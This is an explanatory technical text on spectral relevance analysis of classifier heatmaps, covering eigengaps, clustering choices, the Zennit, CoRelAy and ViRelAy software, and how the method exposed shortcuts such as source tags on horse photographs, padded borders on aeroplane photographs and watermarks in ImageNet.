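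Relevance maps of real photographs rarely form completely separate groups. Suppose an extra link with a weight of 0.1 joins C and F. The graph is now in one piece, so only one eigenvalue can be exactly zero. But giving A, B and C the number 1 and D, E and F the number −1 still gives a small sum, 0.1 × 2² = 0.4, because the numbers differ only across the weak link. For the normalised Laplacian, we divide this by the sum of the squared numbers weighted by degree, which is 12.2, and get about 0.033.

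The true second eigenvalue is slightly lower, at 0.031, because moving C and F slightly closer together reduces the difference across the link. The full set of eigenvalues is now about 0, 0.03, 1.45, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.52. An eigenvalue near zero therefore indicates a nearly separate group, and the eigenvalue's size reflects how much link weight would have to be removed to separate the group completely.

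### Reading the eigengap

For the two separate triangles, the first two eigenvalues are zero and the third is 1.5. With the weak link, the eigenvalues rise by 0.03, then by 1.42, then by no more than 0.05 at a time. In both cases the large jump comes after the second eigenvalue, which indicates two groups.

The jump is harder to read when groups overlap. Lapuschkin and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from von Luxburg, in which points on a line form four groups centred at 2, 4, 6 and 8. When each group has a standard deviation of 0.2, the first four eigenvalues are zero and a clear jump follows. At 0.4, those four are no longer all zero, but the jump still comes after the fourth. At 0.8, there is no distinct jump, even though the points come from four groups. A missing eigengap is not evidence that a classifier uses only one strategy, because several strategies may produce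 overlapping maps.

A graph that applies the Gaussian kernel to every pair of points always has exactly one zero eigenvalue, because every weight is positive and the graph is therefore connected. Counting exact zeros would then suggest a single group, even if the data contain several. The eigenvectors can still show the grouping. In von Luxburg's tutorial, which uses such a graph for 200 points in four groups, the first eigenvector was constant. The signs of the second separated groups 1 and 2 from groups 3 and 4, those of the third separated 1 and 4 from 2 and 3, and those of the fourth separated 1 and 3 from 2 and 4.

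For the six maps, the number of groups the eigenvalues suggest depends on the kernel width σ. With σ = 0.2 and links between all pairs, the second eigenvalue is about 0.00002 and the third about 1.5, so there are clearly two groups. With σ = 1, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.96 and four values near 1.26. The largest jump now comes after the first eigenvalue, which suggests one group.

### From eigenvectors to clusters

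The eigengap gives a number of groups but does not assign any map to one. For that, the user writes the first few eigenvectors side by side as columns and reads across the rows. Each row contains the coordinates of one map. With the weak link between C and F, the first two eigenvectors of the normalised Laplacian give:

| Map | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.40 | 0.41 |
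| C | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| F | 0.41 | −0.40 |
| D and E | 0.40 | −0.41 |

A, B and C are now almost at one point, and D, E and F are almost at another, so *k-means* finds the two groups easily. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Von Luxburg's version for this Laplacian scales each row to length 1 before running k-means, because maps with more links would otherwise have larger coordinates than other maps in the same group.

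*DBSCAN* forms clusters where enough points lie within a set distance of one another, and leaves isolated points unassigned. The user has to choose the distance and the minimum number of points, but not the number of clusters. Leaving points unassigned seems useful for relevance maps, since some images do not belong to any recurring strategy.

Lapuschkin and colleagues made little use of the coordinates. They inferred the number and arrangement of groups from the eigenvalues and drew the maps from the original table of links. Anders and colleagues used the coordinates for both the clustering and the drawing, so the coloured clusters match the groups visible on the plane.

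### Why not run k-means on the maps themselves?

Lapuschkin and colleagues do not explicitly say why they chose spectral clustering, beyond mentioning its "interesting analytic properties". One plausible reason is that the eigenvalues quickly indicate which classes deserve a closer look, before anyone has chosen a number of clusters. Another is the shape of the groups that relevance maps tend to form.

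k-means works best when each group is compact, because it tries to minimise the squared distances between maps and the centres of their clusters. The scattered maps of a moving object do not suit it. Suppose a fox fills two adjacent cells in a row of nine, with half the relevance in each, so that there are eight possible positions. There are 120 photographs for each position, and another 40 photographs where all the relevance is on a logo in a separate corner cell. Putting all 960 fox maps in one cluster and the 40 logo maps in the other gives a total squared distance of 367.5. Splitting the foxes into left and right halves, with the logo maps added to one half, gives only 315. k-means with two clusters would therefore not settle on the logo as the best division, even though the logo maps are all identical.

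A nearest-neighbour graph can keep the fox maps together. In real photographs, foxes also stand in intermediate positions, so the map of a fox on the far left links to the map of one slightly further right, and so on across the picture. This chain joins the maps at the two ends, even though they have no relevant cells in common. If the logo maps link mainly to one another, they form a separate part of the graph.

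TUE-ML's *Spectral Clustering* shows a similar case with points on two circles, one inside the other. Linking each point to its six nearest neighbours gives strong connections within each circle. k-means on the original positions cannot separate the circles, because its boundary between two clusters is always a straight line.

Spectral clustering can still split fox maps by the position of the fox, as k-means does. A long chain of maps has small eigenvalues even when there is no natural place to divide it, because cutting it in the middle breaks few links. For example, if eight maps form a chain in which each links only to the next, the second eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian is about 0.10. Spectral clustering is unnecessary when the groups are compact and far apart, as with the six example maps, where k-means would find the same groups from the original numbers.

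Another difficulty is that spectral clustering tends to favour balanced groups. Von Luxburg's tutorial notes that dividing a graph by removing as little link weight as possible often just cuts off a single point. The *normalised cut* avoids this by dividing the weight removed by each group's total degree and adding the results. Finding the best normalised cut exactly is infeasible for large graphs, so spectral clustering with a normalised Laplacian solves an easier, approximate version.

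The normalised cut's preference for balanced groups can be a disadvantage when an artefact appears in only a few images. Suppose there are 1,000 fox maps with seven links each, and ten of them show a logo. If each logo map has one link to a map without a logo, separating the logo group cuts ten links out of a total degree of 70, for a normalised cut of about 0.14. If only 5% of all links cross between foxes on the left and foxes on the right, dividing the maps by position gives about 0.10. Lower values are better, so the division by position ranks above the division by logo. The logo group can still show up in a later eigenvector, but a user who keeps only the first two may miss it.

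### What the settings control

The number of neighbours determines how small a group can be and still be separated from the other maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues use log(n) neighbours for n maps, following von Luxburg's recommendation. With the natural logarithm, this gives about two neighbours for the six example maps and seven for 1,000 fox maps. If only five fox maps show a logo, each has four others like it, so with seven neighbours each must also link to at least three maps without the logo.

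If each of the six maps is linked to three neighbours instead of two, every map has to link to the other triangle. With all links given a weight of 1, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.67, 1.2, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.47, and the largest jump, from 0 to 0.67, now suggests a single group. Weighting the links with a Gaussian kernel of width 0.2 would avoid the problem here, because the links between the triangles would have weights of about 0.00001. With too few neighbours, the graph can break into small pieces that reflect gaps in the data more than different strategies.

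The number of eigenvectors determines how many coordinates each map has. Two groups can overlap if there are too few, while too many add differences within groups. In the example with the weak link, the third eigenvector separates C and F from the other four maps. If the user keeps three eigenvectors but runs k-means with two clusters, grouping C with F fits about as well as the correct clustering.

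The number of clusters is a separate choice from the number of eigenvalues kept, although the eigengap can suggest a value for both. Too many clusters usually split foxes by size or position, while too few can merge the logo maps with the rest. Running k-means with several different numbers of clusters avoids committing to one. The example pipeline in *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) keeps eight eigenvalues and runs k-means for every number of clusters from 2 to 20.

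The similarity measure can also be changed. Anders, Neumann and colleagues mention structural similarity between images as an alternative to Euclidean distance. Critical Data's *SpRAy (Heatmap Clustering)*, the documentation of another open-source implementation, suggests starting with cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of two maps and ignores their overall strength. The same documentation warns against using the method when there are very few images, because the clusters become unstable, or when the maps are very noisy or poorly aligned.

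*t-SNE* draws the maps as points on a plane, keeping maps with high similarity close together. Its perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours per point that the drawing is meant to preserve. Its early exaggeration temporarily strengthens the attraction between similar points, which helps separate groups form. Lapuschkin and colleagues set perplexity to 7 and early exaggeration to 6, and say that small changes to either make little difference. *UMAP* serves the same purpose and also has a setting for the number of neighbours.

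These settings change the plot but not the clusters. In a t-SNE plot, the sizes of the groups and the distances between them are not very informative. The plot and the clusters both start from the same links or the same coordinates, so agreement between them is not independent evidence that the groups are real.

### What a person still has to do

Lapuschkin and colleagues call their method semi-automated. A computer can calculate the maps, graph, eigenvalues and clusters, but a person has to choose the settings and decide which classes and clusters to inspect. The separability score now helps them choose the classes.

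A person also has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common. *Analyzing Machine Learning Classifiers and Datasets*, a guide to the ViRelAy tool, describes how to do this with the horse classifier from the 2019 study. The user compares several drawings of a class, looks for small groups away from the main one, and opens several images from such a group together, since the shared feature may not be obvious from one. The user then lays the relevance maps over the images to check whether the classifier relied on that feature.

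In that example, the k-means clusters were not very informative, and the guide recommends looking for groups in the t-SNE plot instead. Selecting groups by eye brings back some of the investigator bias that clustering should reduce, though the investigator now has far fewer things to look at. Running the same clustering on the images themselves, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, provides a useful comparison. A group that appears among the relevance maps but not among the images is less likely to reflect only an obvious similarity between the photographs.

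A class can form one even cloud of points when the classifier relies on an irrelevant feature, although the guide also suggests that such a cloud means the classifier has learned a robust and coherent strategy. If every fox photograph had the same logo in the same corner, the maps could form a single tight cloud because the classifier relied on the logo every time. There would be no small group to find, but opening a few maps from the main cloud would reveal the reliance on the logo, so it is worth looking at examples from every cluster, including the largest.

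### Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy

Anders, Neumann and colleagues provide three open-source packages for this work. Several of these researchers, including Lapuschkin, also helped develop SpRAy. The packages pass results to each other as files, so a user can replace one and keep the others.

*Zennit* computes the relevance maps for models built with PyTorch, a library for neural networks. It uses PyTorch's procedure for sending gradients backwards through a network, but replaces the gradients with relevance scores at each layer. The user can assign a different propagation rule to each type of layer or choose a ready-made combination. When the standard rules do not suit a network's structure, Zennit can temporarily rearrange the network, for instance by merging a layer that only rescales values into the layer next to it. It also includes other attribution methods, such as Integrated Gradients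 and SmoothGrad.

*CoRelAy* clusters the maps. Its ready-made SpRAy pipeline has separate components for preparing the maps, measuring distances, building the graph, computing the Laplacian, finding the embedding and assigning clusters. Users can swap any component and run several versions side by side. CoRelAy can also save intermediate results, so users who change only the number of clusters don't have to recompute the eigenvectors. It runs on a single machine, which Anders, Neumann and colleagues consider enough for most such analyses, even with collections as large as ImageNet.

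*ViRelAy* is a web application for inspecting the results. It shows the drawing of a class with its clusters in different colours, next to a plot of the eigenvalues. Users can select points to see the images, their relevance maps, or the maps laid over grey versions of the images. They can switch between classes, clusterings and drawings, share a view as a link, and load several projects at once to compare attribution methods. Users have to judge for themselves whether a cluster reflects a shortcut.

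Critical Data's implementation accepts maps from any attribution method and reports each cluster's size, how concentrated its relevance is, and an average map. It also uses rules of thumb to assign a risk level for Clever Hans behaviour. This risk level may help users decide what to inspect first, but a small cluster with concentrated relevance could just as well contain images of distant foxes that take up only a few pixels.

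Anders, Neumann and colleagues checked their software on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They set up ten two-class tasks and added a 2-by-2-pixel grey square to the top left corner of half the training images in one class. For comparison, they trained other networks on the unmarked images. When they put the square on the opposite class in the test images, the networks trained with the square were consistently less accurate than the others, which confirmed that they had learned the shortcut. The relevance maps of the networks trained with the square also formed more clearly separated clusters, but only in some of the tasks. The software can therefore detect a planted shortcut, but a class without clearly separated clusters may still contain one.

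## The source tags on horse photographs and the padded borders of aeroplane photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested SpRAy on two classifiers that had accidentally learned shortcuts. One relied on a source tag printed on some horse photographs, and the other on the padded borders of some aeroplane photographs. Clustering recovered the tag shortcut, which the researchers already knew about, and led them to discover the padding shortcut.

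### The photographs and the two classifiers

The photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2007) describes 9,963 photographs with 24,640 labelled objects from 20 classes, such as horses, aeroplanes, boats and sofas. Half of the photographs are for training and half for testing. Most classes are small. The training half has 287 photographs with a horse and 238 with an aeroplane, compared with 2,008 with a person.

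A photograph of a rider belongs to both "horse" and "person", so a classifier gives each class its own score and a separate yes or no. The benchmark measures performance by *average precision*. Roughly, this means ranking all test photographs by their "horse" score and, at each photograph that does show a horse, noting what share of the photographs up to that point show horses. Average precision is the mean of these shares. If three photographs showed horses, at ranks 1, 2 and 4, the shares would be 100%, 100% and 75%, and the average precision would be about 92%.

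The first classifier is a *Fisher vector classifier*, an older design that uses small patches of the photograph instead of a neural network. It measures how the patches of a greyscale version of the photograph differ from 256 typical kinds of patch, both for the whole photograph and for seven parts of it (three strips and four quarters). A linear classifier for each class then takes a weighted sum of the resulting numbers.

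The second is a neural network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. They cut five overlapping squares from each photograph and added mirror images, which gave 115,300 training images.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Neural network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | 1.15 |
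| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | 6.32 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | 9.00 |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | 24.46 |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% | 34.87 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% | 12.13 |

The network scores much higher on average, but the two classifiers score nearly the same on horses. Someone who had only these scores would conclude that both had learned to recognise horses about equally well.

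### How people found the tag

The group behind SpRAy had found the tag more than three years earlier. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) computed LRP maps for the same two classifiers and looked at them. On one horse photograph, the network's relevance was on the horse, but almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance was in the bottom left corner, where they found a small copyright tag when they looked more closely.

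About a fifth of the horse photographs had similar tags, in both the training and the test half. They came from a single horse-themed picture site. Researchers had used the benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

The average map also revealed this tag, so clustering wasn't needed to find it. When Bach and colleagues averaged the Fisher vector classifier's maps over a sample of horse photographs, the bottom left corner was still bright because the tag was common, was nearly always in the same place, and received a lot of relevance.

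Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Fisher vector classifier learned the tag. The training set was small and not very varied, and the classifier uses separate numbers for each quarter of the photograph. A tag that always appears in the bottom left therefore affects the same few numbers every time, and the linear classifier can give those numbers large weights.

The network, by contrast, had already trained on many animals in ImageNet, including zebras and sorrel horses, so fine-tuning only had to connect what it had learned to a new label. This explanation seems plausible, but the two classifiers also learned from different editions of PASCAL VOC. If fewer of the 2012 horse photographs had the tag, the network would have had less opportunity to learn it.

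### Four groups of horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues ran SpRAy on the test photographs of each class to see whether clustering could recover the tag. The test half has about as many horse photographs as the training half, so their rule of log(n) neighbours gives about six neighbours per heatmap. Probably between 55 and 60 of the test horse photographs are tagged, which is enough for a tagged photograph's nearest neighbours to be mostly other tagged photographs.

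For the Fisher vector classifier, the eigenvalues showed clear gaps after the third and the fourth. Looking at examples from the clusters, the researchers identified four strategies for "horse":

- a horse with a rider
- a source tag on an upright photograph
- a source tag on a wide photograph
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings of riding competitions

In the t-SNE plot, the two tag groups were separate from the main cloud. The hurdle photographs seem to have been less separate, which may be why the eigenvalues had a gap after the third as well as after the fourth.

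Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy produced this summary "without any human interaction". This overstates it, because a person had to look at the photographs to see that one group had tags and another had hurdles.

The method would probably have led someone to the horse photographs even if they did not already know about the source tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues ranked all 20 classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue, which is low when a class splits easily into groups. For the Fisher vector classifier, "horse" came first and "boat" second, with a noticeable gap before "car" in third place.

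The Fisher vector classifier recognised boats by the water around and below them, and the boats themselves often counted as evidence against "boat" because they hid the water. It classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane" rather than "boat". For the neural network, the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat".

The four groups show that the classifier used more than the source tag to detect horses, contrary to a common version of the story. BIFOLD's *Horses, airplanes, and the question of what explainable AI actually explains*, a retrospective from a Berlin research institute, describes a classifier that detected horses by a copyright watermark and not by the animals. A classifier that relied on the tag alone would find only about one horse in five, which is incompatible with an average precision of 80.45%. It must have recognised most of the other horses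 in some other way. Many of the untagged photographs come from riding competitions, and the clusters suggest that the classifier recognised these horses by riders, hurdles and other surroundings. The horses themselves received relatively little relevance, so BIFOLD's description is right that the classifier relied little on the animals, but it leaves out the surroundings.

### Removing the tag and pasting it onto a car

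Lapuschkin and colleagues edited the tag out of horse photographs to check that the tag itself mattered. The Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped, and in the example they show, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. The relevance in the corner disappeared, while the rest of the map stayed the same. The neural network's score and map hardly changed.

They also did the reverse, placing a Ferrari sports car on a green meadow and then pasting the tag into the corner. The Fisher vector classifier correctly detected no horse until the tag was added. The meadow was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the change. But the grass may have already brought the score close to the threshold, so a car on a city street would have been a harder test.

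To look beyond these edits of individual pictures, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the horse photographs with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier recognised a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, whereas the network recognised about the same share of both. The network's result suggests that the tagged photographs, which all came from one site, were not simply easier to recognise.

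The edits matter because a tag can be bright in a relevance map even if the classifier never learned to use it. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this with the horse study in mind. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In one version, 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, so the watermark didn't help predict the animal. The third had no watermarks.

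The networks from the first version had learned to use the watermark. Their performance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. But the maps barely showed this. Pixels in the watermark area received about twice the average relevance when a watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, whichever photographs the network had been trained on. Whether the watermark had been informative during training explained only 2% to 3% of the variation. The watermark received the most relevance from networks trained without watermarks.

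Clark and colleagues obtained similar results with five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP with the settings from the horse study. They conclude that the maps mostly highlight whatever stands out in the picture. They also looked for the main pattern of variation across the maps of all watermarked photographs, and the watermark was clearly visible in it for all three kinds of network. They did not run SpRAy, but this result means that clustering might separate watermarked from unwatermarked photographs even if the classifier ignores the watermark.

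This is a serious objection to reading a cluster as a decision strategy, but it applies only partly to the horse photographs. Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every relevance score, so evidence for "dog" and evidence against it looked the same. In the horse study, the neural network's map did not highlight the tag, although the tag was just as visible to it as to the Fisher vector classifier. Removing or adding the tag also changed the Fisher vector classifier's predictions, so the conclusion about that classifier does not depend on the maps.

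### The padded borders of aeroplane photographs

In 2015, Bach and colleagues concluded that the neural network relied on the objects themselves and ignored their surroundings. They had looked at individual maps, and had also divided the average relevance of pixels outside the box marking an object by the average inside it. "Aeroplane" was among the classes for which the network seemed to use the surroundings least. Clustering the same network's maps later showed that it did use the surroundings for some aeroplanes.

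The problem came from how the researchers prepared the photographs. The network accepts only square images, so they shrank each photograph until its longer side was 256 pixels, filled the missing space by repeating the edge pixels, and cut out a 227 by 227 pixel square.

For example, a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels shrinks to 256 by 192 and needs 64 extra rows, 32 at the top and 32 at the bottom. Cropping the result to its central square leaves about 18 rows of padding at each end, together roughly 15% of the network's input. The repeated pixels form stripes of different colours if the photograph has grass or buildings at the edge, and a smooth blue band if it has clear sky there.

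Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed the "aeroplane" class because it had the third-lowest second eigenvalue of the network's 20 classes and unusually large gaps between several of its smallest eigenvalues. In the t-SNE plot, a small group of heatmaps lay apart from the others. These heatmaps were brightest along the padded top and bottom borders of the images.

Unlike the tag, the padded borders were a new finding. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed them when inspecting heatmaps by hand, and their measure of context had not revealed them either. That measure was an average over all aeroplane photographs, so it would hardly change if the network used the padding for a small group of them. The researchers also think the network did not mainly depend on the borders to recognise aeroplanes, which would have made the effect of the padding even harder to see in an average.

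This is still only one discovery, and the people who made it could guess what the bright bands were because they had written the padding step themselves. An outside auditor who had the network and the photographs but did not know how the developers had prepared them might have seen the same cluster and been unable to explain it.

### What happened when the padding changed

To check their explanation, Lapuschkin and colleagues prepared the test photographs in five other ways. They filled the borders with mirrored parts of the photograph, sky blue, a random colour or random noise, or cropped the photograph to a square so that it needed no padding. They then compared the average "aeroplane" score with the score for the original padding.

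For photographs of aeroplanes, every alternative padding lowered the average score. Noise lowered it the most, a single random colour less, and sky blue much less still, though sky blue slightly raised the score in the two examples shown. With noise, the border no longer counted as evidence for "aeroplane", but the relevance in the middle of the picture stayed almost the same.

The result with noise is not very convincing alone, because noise is unlike anything in the training photographs and might lower the score of any class. Cropping is also hard to interpret, since it enlarges the aeroplane and can cut off parts of it. Comparing sky blue with random colours gives better evidence, because both make a smooth border and the difference must come from the colour.

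The photographs without aeroplanes provide the best evidence. When Lapuschkin and colleagues added a smooth border of a suitable colour to these photographs, the average "aeroplane" score went up. Mirroring, cropping and noise all lowered the score. The increase was larger for the roughly 3,800 wide photographs, which need padding at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 upright ones, which need it on the left and right. This matches the relevance maps, which were brightest at the top and bottom.

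According to the researchers, someone who photographs an aeroplane in flight points the camera upwards, which leaves roofs and trees out of the picture. The network learned to associate smooth, sky-coloured areas at the top and bottom with aeroplanes, and the padding made those areas larger and smoother. The shortcut therefore comes partly from the padding and partly from the way people photograph aeroplanes. A developer could remove the padding by preparing the photographs differently, but the network might still treat plain sky as evidence for an aeroplane.

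Lapuschkin and colleagues warn that the network might often report aeroplanes that are not there if someone connected it to a camera pointing at the sky. The padding tests make this plausible but do not show how often it would happen, because a higher score does not always change the network's answer from "no" to "yes".

In the press release for the study, Bernstein Network's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), Klaus-Robert Müller, one of the researchers, called it "quite conceivable" that as many as half of the AI systems in use relied on Clever Hans strategies. The study cannot support that estimate, because it examined only two image classifiers on one benchmark and a few networks that play Atari games. It does show that a large network with good test scores can rely on such strategies, which, according to the press release, people had thought unlikely.

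### Clustering the photographs instead of the maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues also ran the same procedure on the photographs themselves, and compared the result with the clusters from each classifier's maps.

| What they clustered for "horse" | Largest or clearest gaps | What the plot showed |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | After the first eigenvalue | One cloud, arranged by similar scenes and colours |
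| Neural network's maps | After the first eigenvalue | One cloud, with a loose grouping by how clearly horse and rider appear |
| Fisher vector classifier's maps | After the third and fourth | Two tag groups apart from the main cloud |

The tag groups appeared only in the maps of the classifier that used the tag. This is good evidence that the groups reflect the classifier's behaviour and not just the contents of the photographs.

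The comparison with the photographs is slightly unfair, though, because the researchers shrank them to the same 20 by 20 grid as the maps. In a photograph 480 pixels wide, each cell covers 24 pixels, so a thin line of text almost disappears into its background. In the maps, each cell holds the sum of the relevance in its area, so a small tag with a lot of relevance stays visible. Clustering small copies of the photographs does not reveal the tag, but a method that compared the photographs in more detail might have found it.

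The comparison between the two classifiers does not have this weakness, because both sets of maps went through the same reduction. The tagged photographs were also the same, so if the tag groups had formed only because those photographs look alike, the groups should have appeared among the network's maps as well.

The aeroplanes are a less clear case. The photographs fell into two broad groups, with aeroplanes either in flight against a clear blue sky or on the ground near runways and airport buildings. The small group whose heatmaps had bright borders came from the photographs of aeroplanes in flight. Clustering only the photographs would have separated sky from ground, which gives little reason for suspicion. The heatmaps were needed to show that the network was using the edges of the image.

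The advice to be most suspicious of groups that appear among the maps but not among the photographs works well for the horses. But the aeroplane photographs with padded borders did look alike, so a user who dismissed every group of maps that resembled a group of photographs might have dismissed the padding.

To recognise aeroplanes, the Fisher vector classifier relied on plain background in the upper part of the picture, especially the top left. It counted trees or parts of the aeroplane as evidence against "aeroplane" when they covered the sky. Lapuschkin and colleagues could see this in the t-SNE plot after a closer look, but it was less apparent in the eigenvalues, so someone who used only the eigenvalues to choose which classes to inspect could have missed it.

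### Comparing predictions instead of maps

Comparing what two classifiers get right is a simpler way to look for odd behaviour, and it needs no relevance maps. Lapuschkin and colleagues tried a version of this that other researchers had used to compare object recognition in humans, monkeys and neural networks. They used the neural network as the reference because it scored better, and looked for classes where the Fisher vector classifier's average precision was very different.

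"Bird", "dog" and "sheep" stood out because the Fisher vector classifier was much worse on them. SpRAy had found suspicious strategies in "horse", "boat" and "aeroplane", but these classes did not stand out. The difference for horses was only 1.15 percentage points.

In the second part of the comparison, the researchers tested which properties of a horse photograph made it easier to recognise. They grouped the photographs by brightness, by the size of the horse, and by the shape of the box around it, which they used as a rough measure of its pose. They also included the two features that SpRAy had highlighted, the tag and the hurdles. The tag made a large difference to the Fisher vector classifier and almost none to the network, but the researchers could test its effect only because someone had already found it.

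The relevance maps showed that only the Fisher vector classifier used hurdles as evidence of a horse, even though both classifiers recognised horses more often in photographs with hurdles. Those photographs also tend to show a tall, narrow horse and rider, because photographers at competitions often take the picture from the front while the horse is in mid-jump. The network's relevance was on the horse and the rider's knees, not on the hurdle, and clustering its maps did not produce a hurdle group.

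Lapuschkin and colleagues compared average scores for whole classes, which is a fairly weak form of this approach. Comparing the two classifiers photograph by photograph might have worked better, because the Fisher vector classifier does unusually well on the tagged horses. A list of horses that it recognised and the network missed could have contained many tagged photographs, but someone would still have had to look through the list and notice a few small letters in the corner.

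## Ranking a thousand ImageNet classes and the watermarks this exposed

PASCAL VOC has 20 classes, so Lapuschkin and colleagues could look at the eigenvalues of every class before choosing which clusters to inspect. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. In *Analyzing ImageNet with Spectral Relevance Analysis*, Anders, Marinč and colleagues (2019) describe checking a thousand eigengaps by hand as time-consuming and exhausting.

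Reading the plots at a minute each would take about 17 hours, which is tedious but possible. Ambiguity is a worse problem, since many of the plots would have overlapping groups that leave no clear jump. Someone judging a thousand times whether a jump is large enough will probably not apply the same standard throughout. Anders and colleagues therefore gave every class a *separability score*, written τ (tau), which measures how cleanly its relevance maps fall into separate clusters. A person can then start with the classes at the top of the ranking. In 2022 Anders and colleagues published an expanded version of the work, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, in the journal *Information Fusion*.

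### Clustering one class at a time

Anders and colleagues used VGG-16, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet. They computed an LRP map of every training image for its correct class and clustered each class separately. A class has about 1,300 images, which make about 844,000 pairs of maps. Comparing every map in ImageNet with every other would take a thousand times as many comparisons as going class by class. But with separate clustering, a watermark on a few images in each of many classes may never form a cluster.

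They kept the maps at their full size of 224 by 224 pixels instead of summing them into a coarse grid. They linked each map to its ten nearest neighbours, because using fewer broke the graph into too many pieces. A link had a weight of 1 if each map was among the other's nearest neighbours and 0.5 if only one was. They computed only 32 eigenvectors per class, which cuts the work roughly fortyfold for 1,300 maps.

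Comparing full-size maps pixel by pixel depends heavily on where an object is in the image. To group objects that appear in different places, Anders and colleagues also tried the *Gromov-Wasserstein distance*, which compares the distances between the most relevant pixels in one map with those in another. Shifting, rotating or mirroring an object leaves these distances unchanged. The method grouped some ring-necked snakes by the head and bright neck, and some great grey owls by the face. But the researchers found these clusters much harder to interpret than those based on ordinary Euclidean distance, so they continued with the Euclidean clusters. This choice partly explains why most of the artefacts they report have a fixed place in the image.

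The preprint's maps used the z-plus rule in most convolutional layers and the epsilon rule above them, a mixture similar to those Sixt and colleagues criticised. Some clusters could therefore reflect conspicuous image features that the network hardly uses.

### From scatter to a score

The score comes from *Fisher discriminant analysis*, a method for finding the direction along which groups of points differ most clearly. *Within-cluster scatter* measures how far the points lie from the centre of their own cluster. *Between-cluster scatter* measures how far the cluster centres lie from the centre of all the points. In the preprint, Anders and colleagues define them as

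S_w = Σₖ Σᵢ (xᵢ − μₖ)(xᵢ − μₖ)ᵀ

S_b = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

where xᵢ is the spectral embedding of a map in cluster k, μₖ is the mean of that cluster, and μ is the mean of all the maps. Both are matrices because the embedding has many coordinates and the points can spread differently in each direction. For one direction v, the scatter is a single number, and the separability of the clustering is the largest value that

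vᵀS_b v / vᵀS_w v

reaches for any direction.

With a single coordinate there is only one direction. Suppose six maps lie at 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, and k-means separates the first three from the last three. The cluster means are 2 and 8, and the overall mean is 5. The between-cluster scatter is 3² + 3² = 18, the within-cluster scatter is 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 4, and the ratio is 4.5. If the maps instead lie at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the within-cluster scatter is still 4, but the between-cluster scatter falls to 4.5 and the ratio to about 1.1.

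To avoid choosing the number of clusters, Anders and colleagues ran k-means with every number from 2 to 30 and took the average ratio as τ. In the small example, the evenly spaced maps have no real groups, but their ratio rises from 1.1 with two clusters to 5.3 when they are split into three pairs, just because the clusters are smaller. The average of these two ratios is 3.2, compared with at least 7.3 for the maps with a gap. This makes τ useful only for comparing classes that went through the same procedure.

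The definition of between-cluster scatter also helps with rare artefacts. Textbook versions usually weight each cluster by its size, but here all clusters count equally. If 20 of 1,300 maps form a small cluster at some distance from the rest, the size-weighted scatter is about a sixteenth of what two equal halves at the same distance would produce. Without weights, it is almost twice what the equal halves would produce. This partly offsets spectral clustering's tendency to form balanced groups, provided that the small group is still separated from the rest by one of the 32 eigenvectors.

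The preprint lists the seven highest and seven lowest scores:

| Highest | τ | Lowest | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 4.77 | Fountain | 0.44 |
| Stethoscope | 1.28 | Home theatre | 0.44 |
| Book jacket | 1.14 | Wallet | 0.43 |
| Bottle cap | 1.13 | Thresher | 0.43 |
| Tennis ball | 1.13 | Pencil sharpener | 0.43 |
| Clumber (a spaniel) | 1.12 | Banister | 0.42 |
| Stole | 1.06 | Sliding door | 0.41 |

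"Laptop" is far ahead because the class contains computer-generated pictures of laptops in identical poses. Their heatmaps are nearly the same, which makes the within-cluster scatter tiny. The other classes have scores close together, so their exact order probably means little.

### Does a high score point to an artefact?

In the later version, Anders and colleagues checked the ranking on three groups of classes: the 20 with the highest τ, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 picked at random. They judged by hand whether each class contained a candidate artefact, then used the *AUC* to measure how well τ ordered the classes within each group. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen class with an artefact has a higher τ than a randomly chosen class without one, so a perfect ordering gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

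Among the top 20 classes, those with artefacts tended to have higher τ scores, and the AUC was high. Among the random classes and those at the bottom of the ranking, the AUC was essentially at chance level, so τ did not help to distinguish classes with artefacts from those without.

Anders and colleagues conclude that a large τ is an "excellent indicator" of Clever Hans behaviour, which goes a little further than this result supports. The AUC for the top 20 depends on the order of those 20 classes, not on how many of them have artefacts. It would be 1 even if "laptop" were the only one with artefacts. A user of the ranking mainly wants to know whether artefacts are more common at the top than elsewhere. They probably are, since the researchers report them only sporadically in the other two groups, but the AUC does not measure this.

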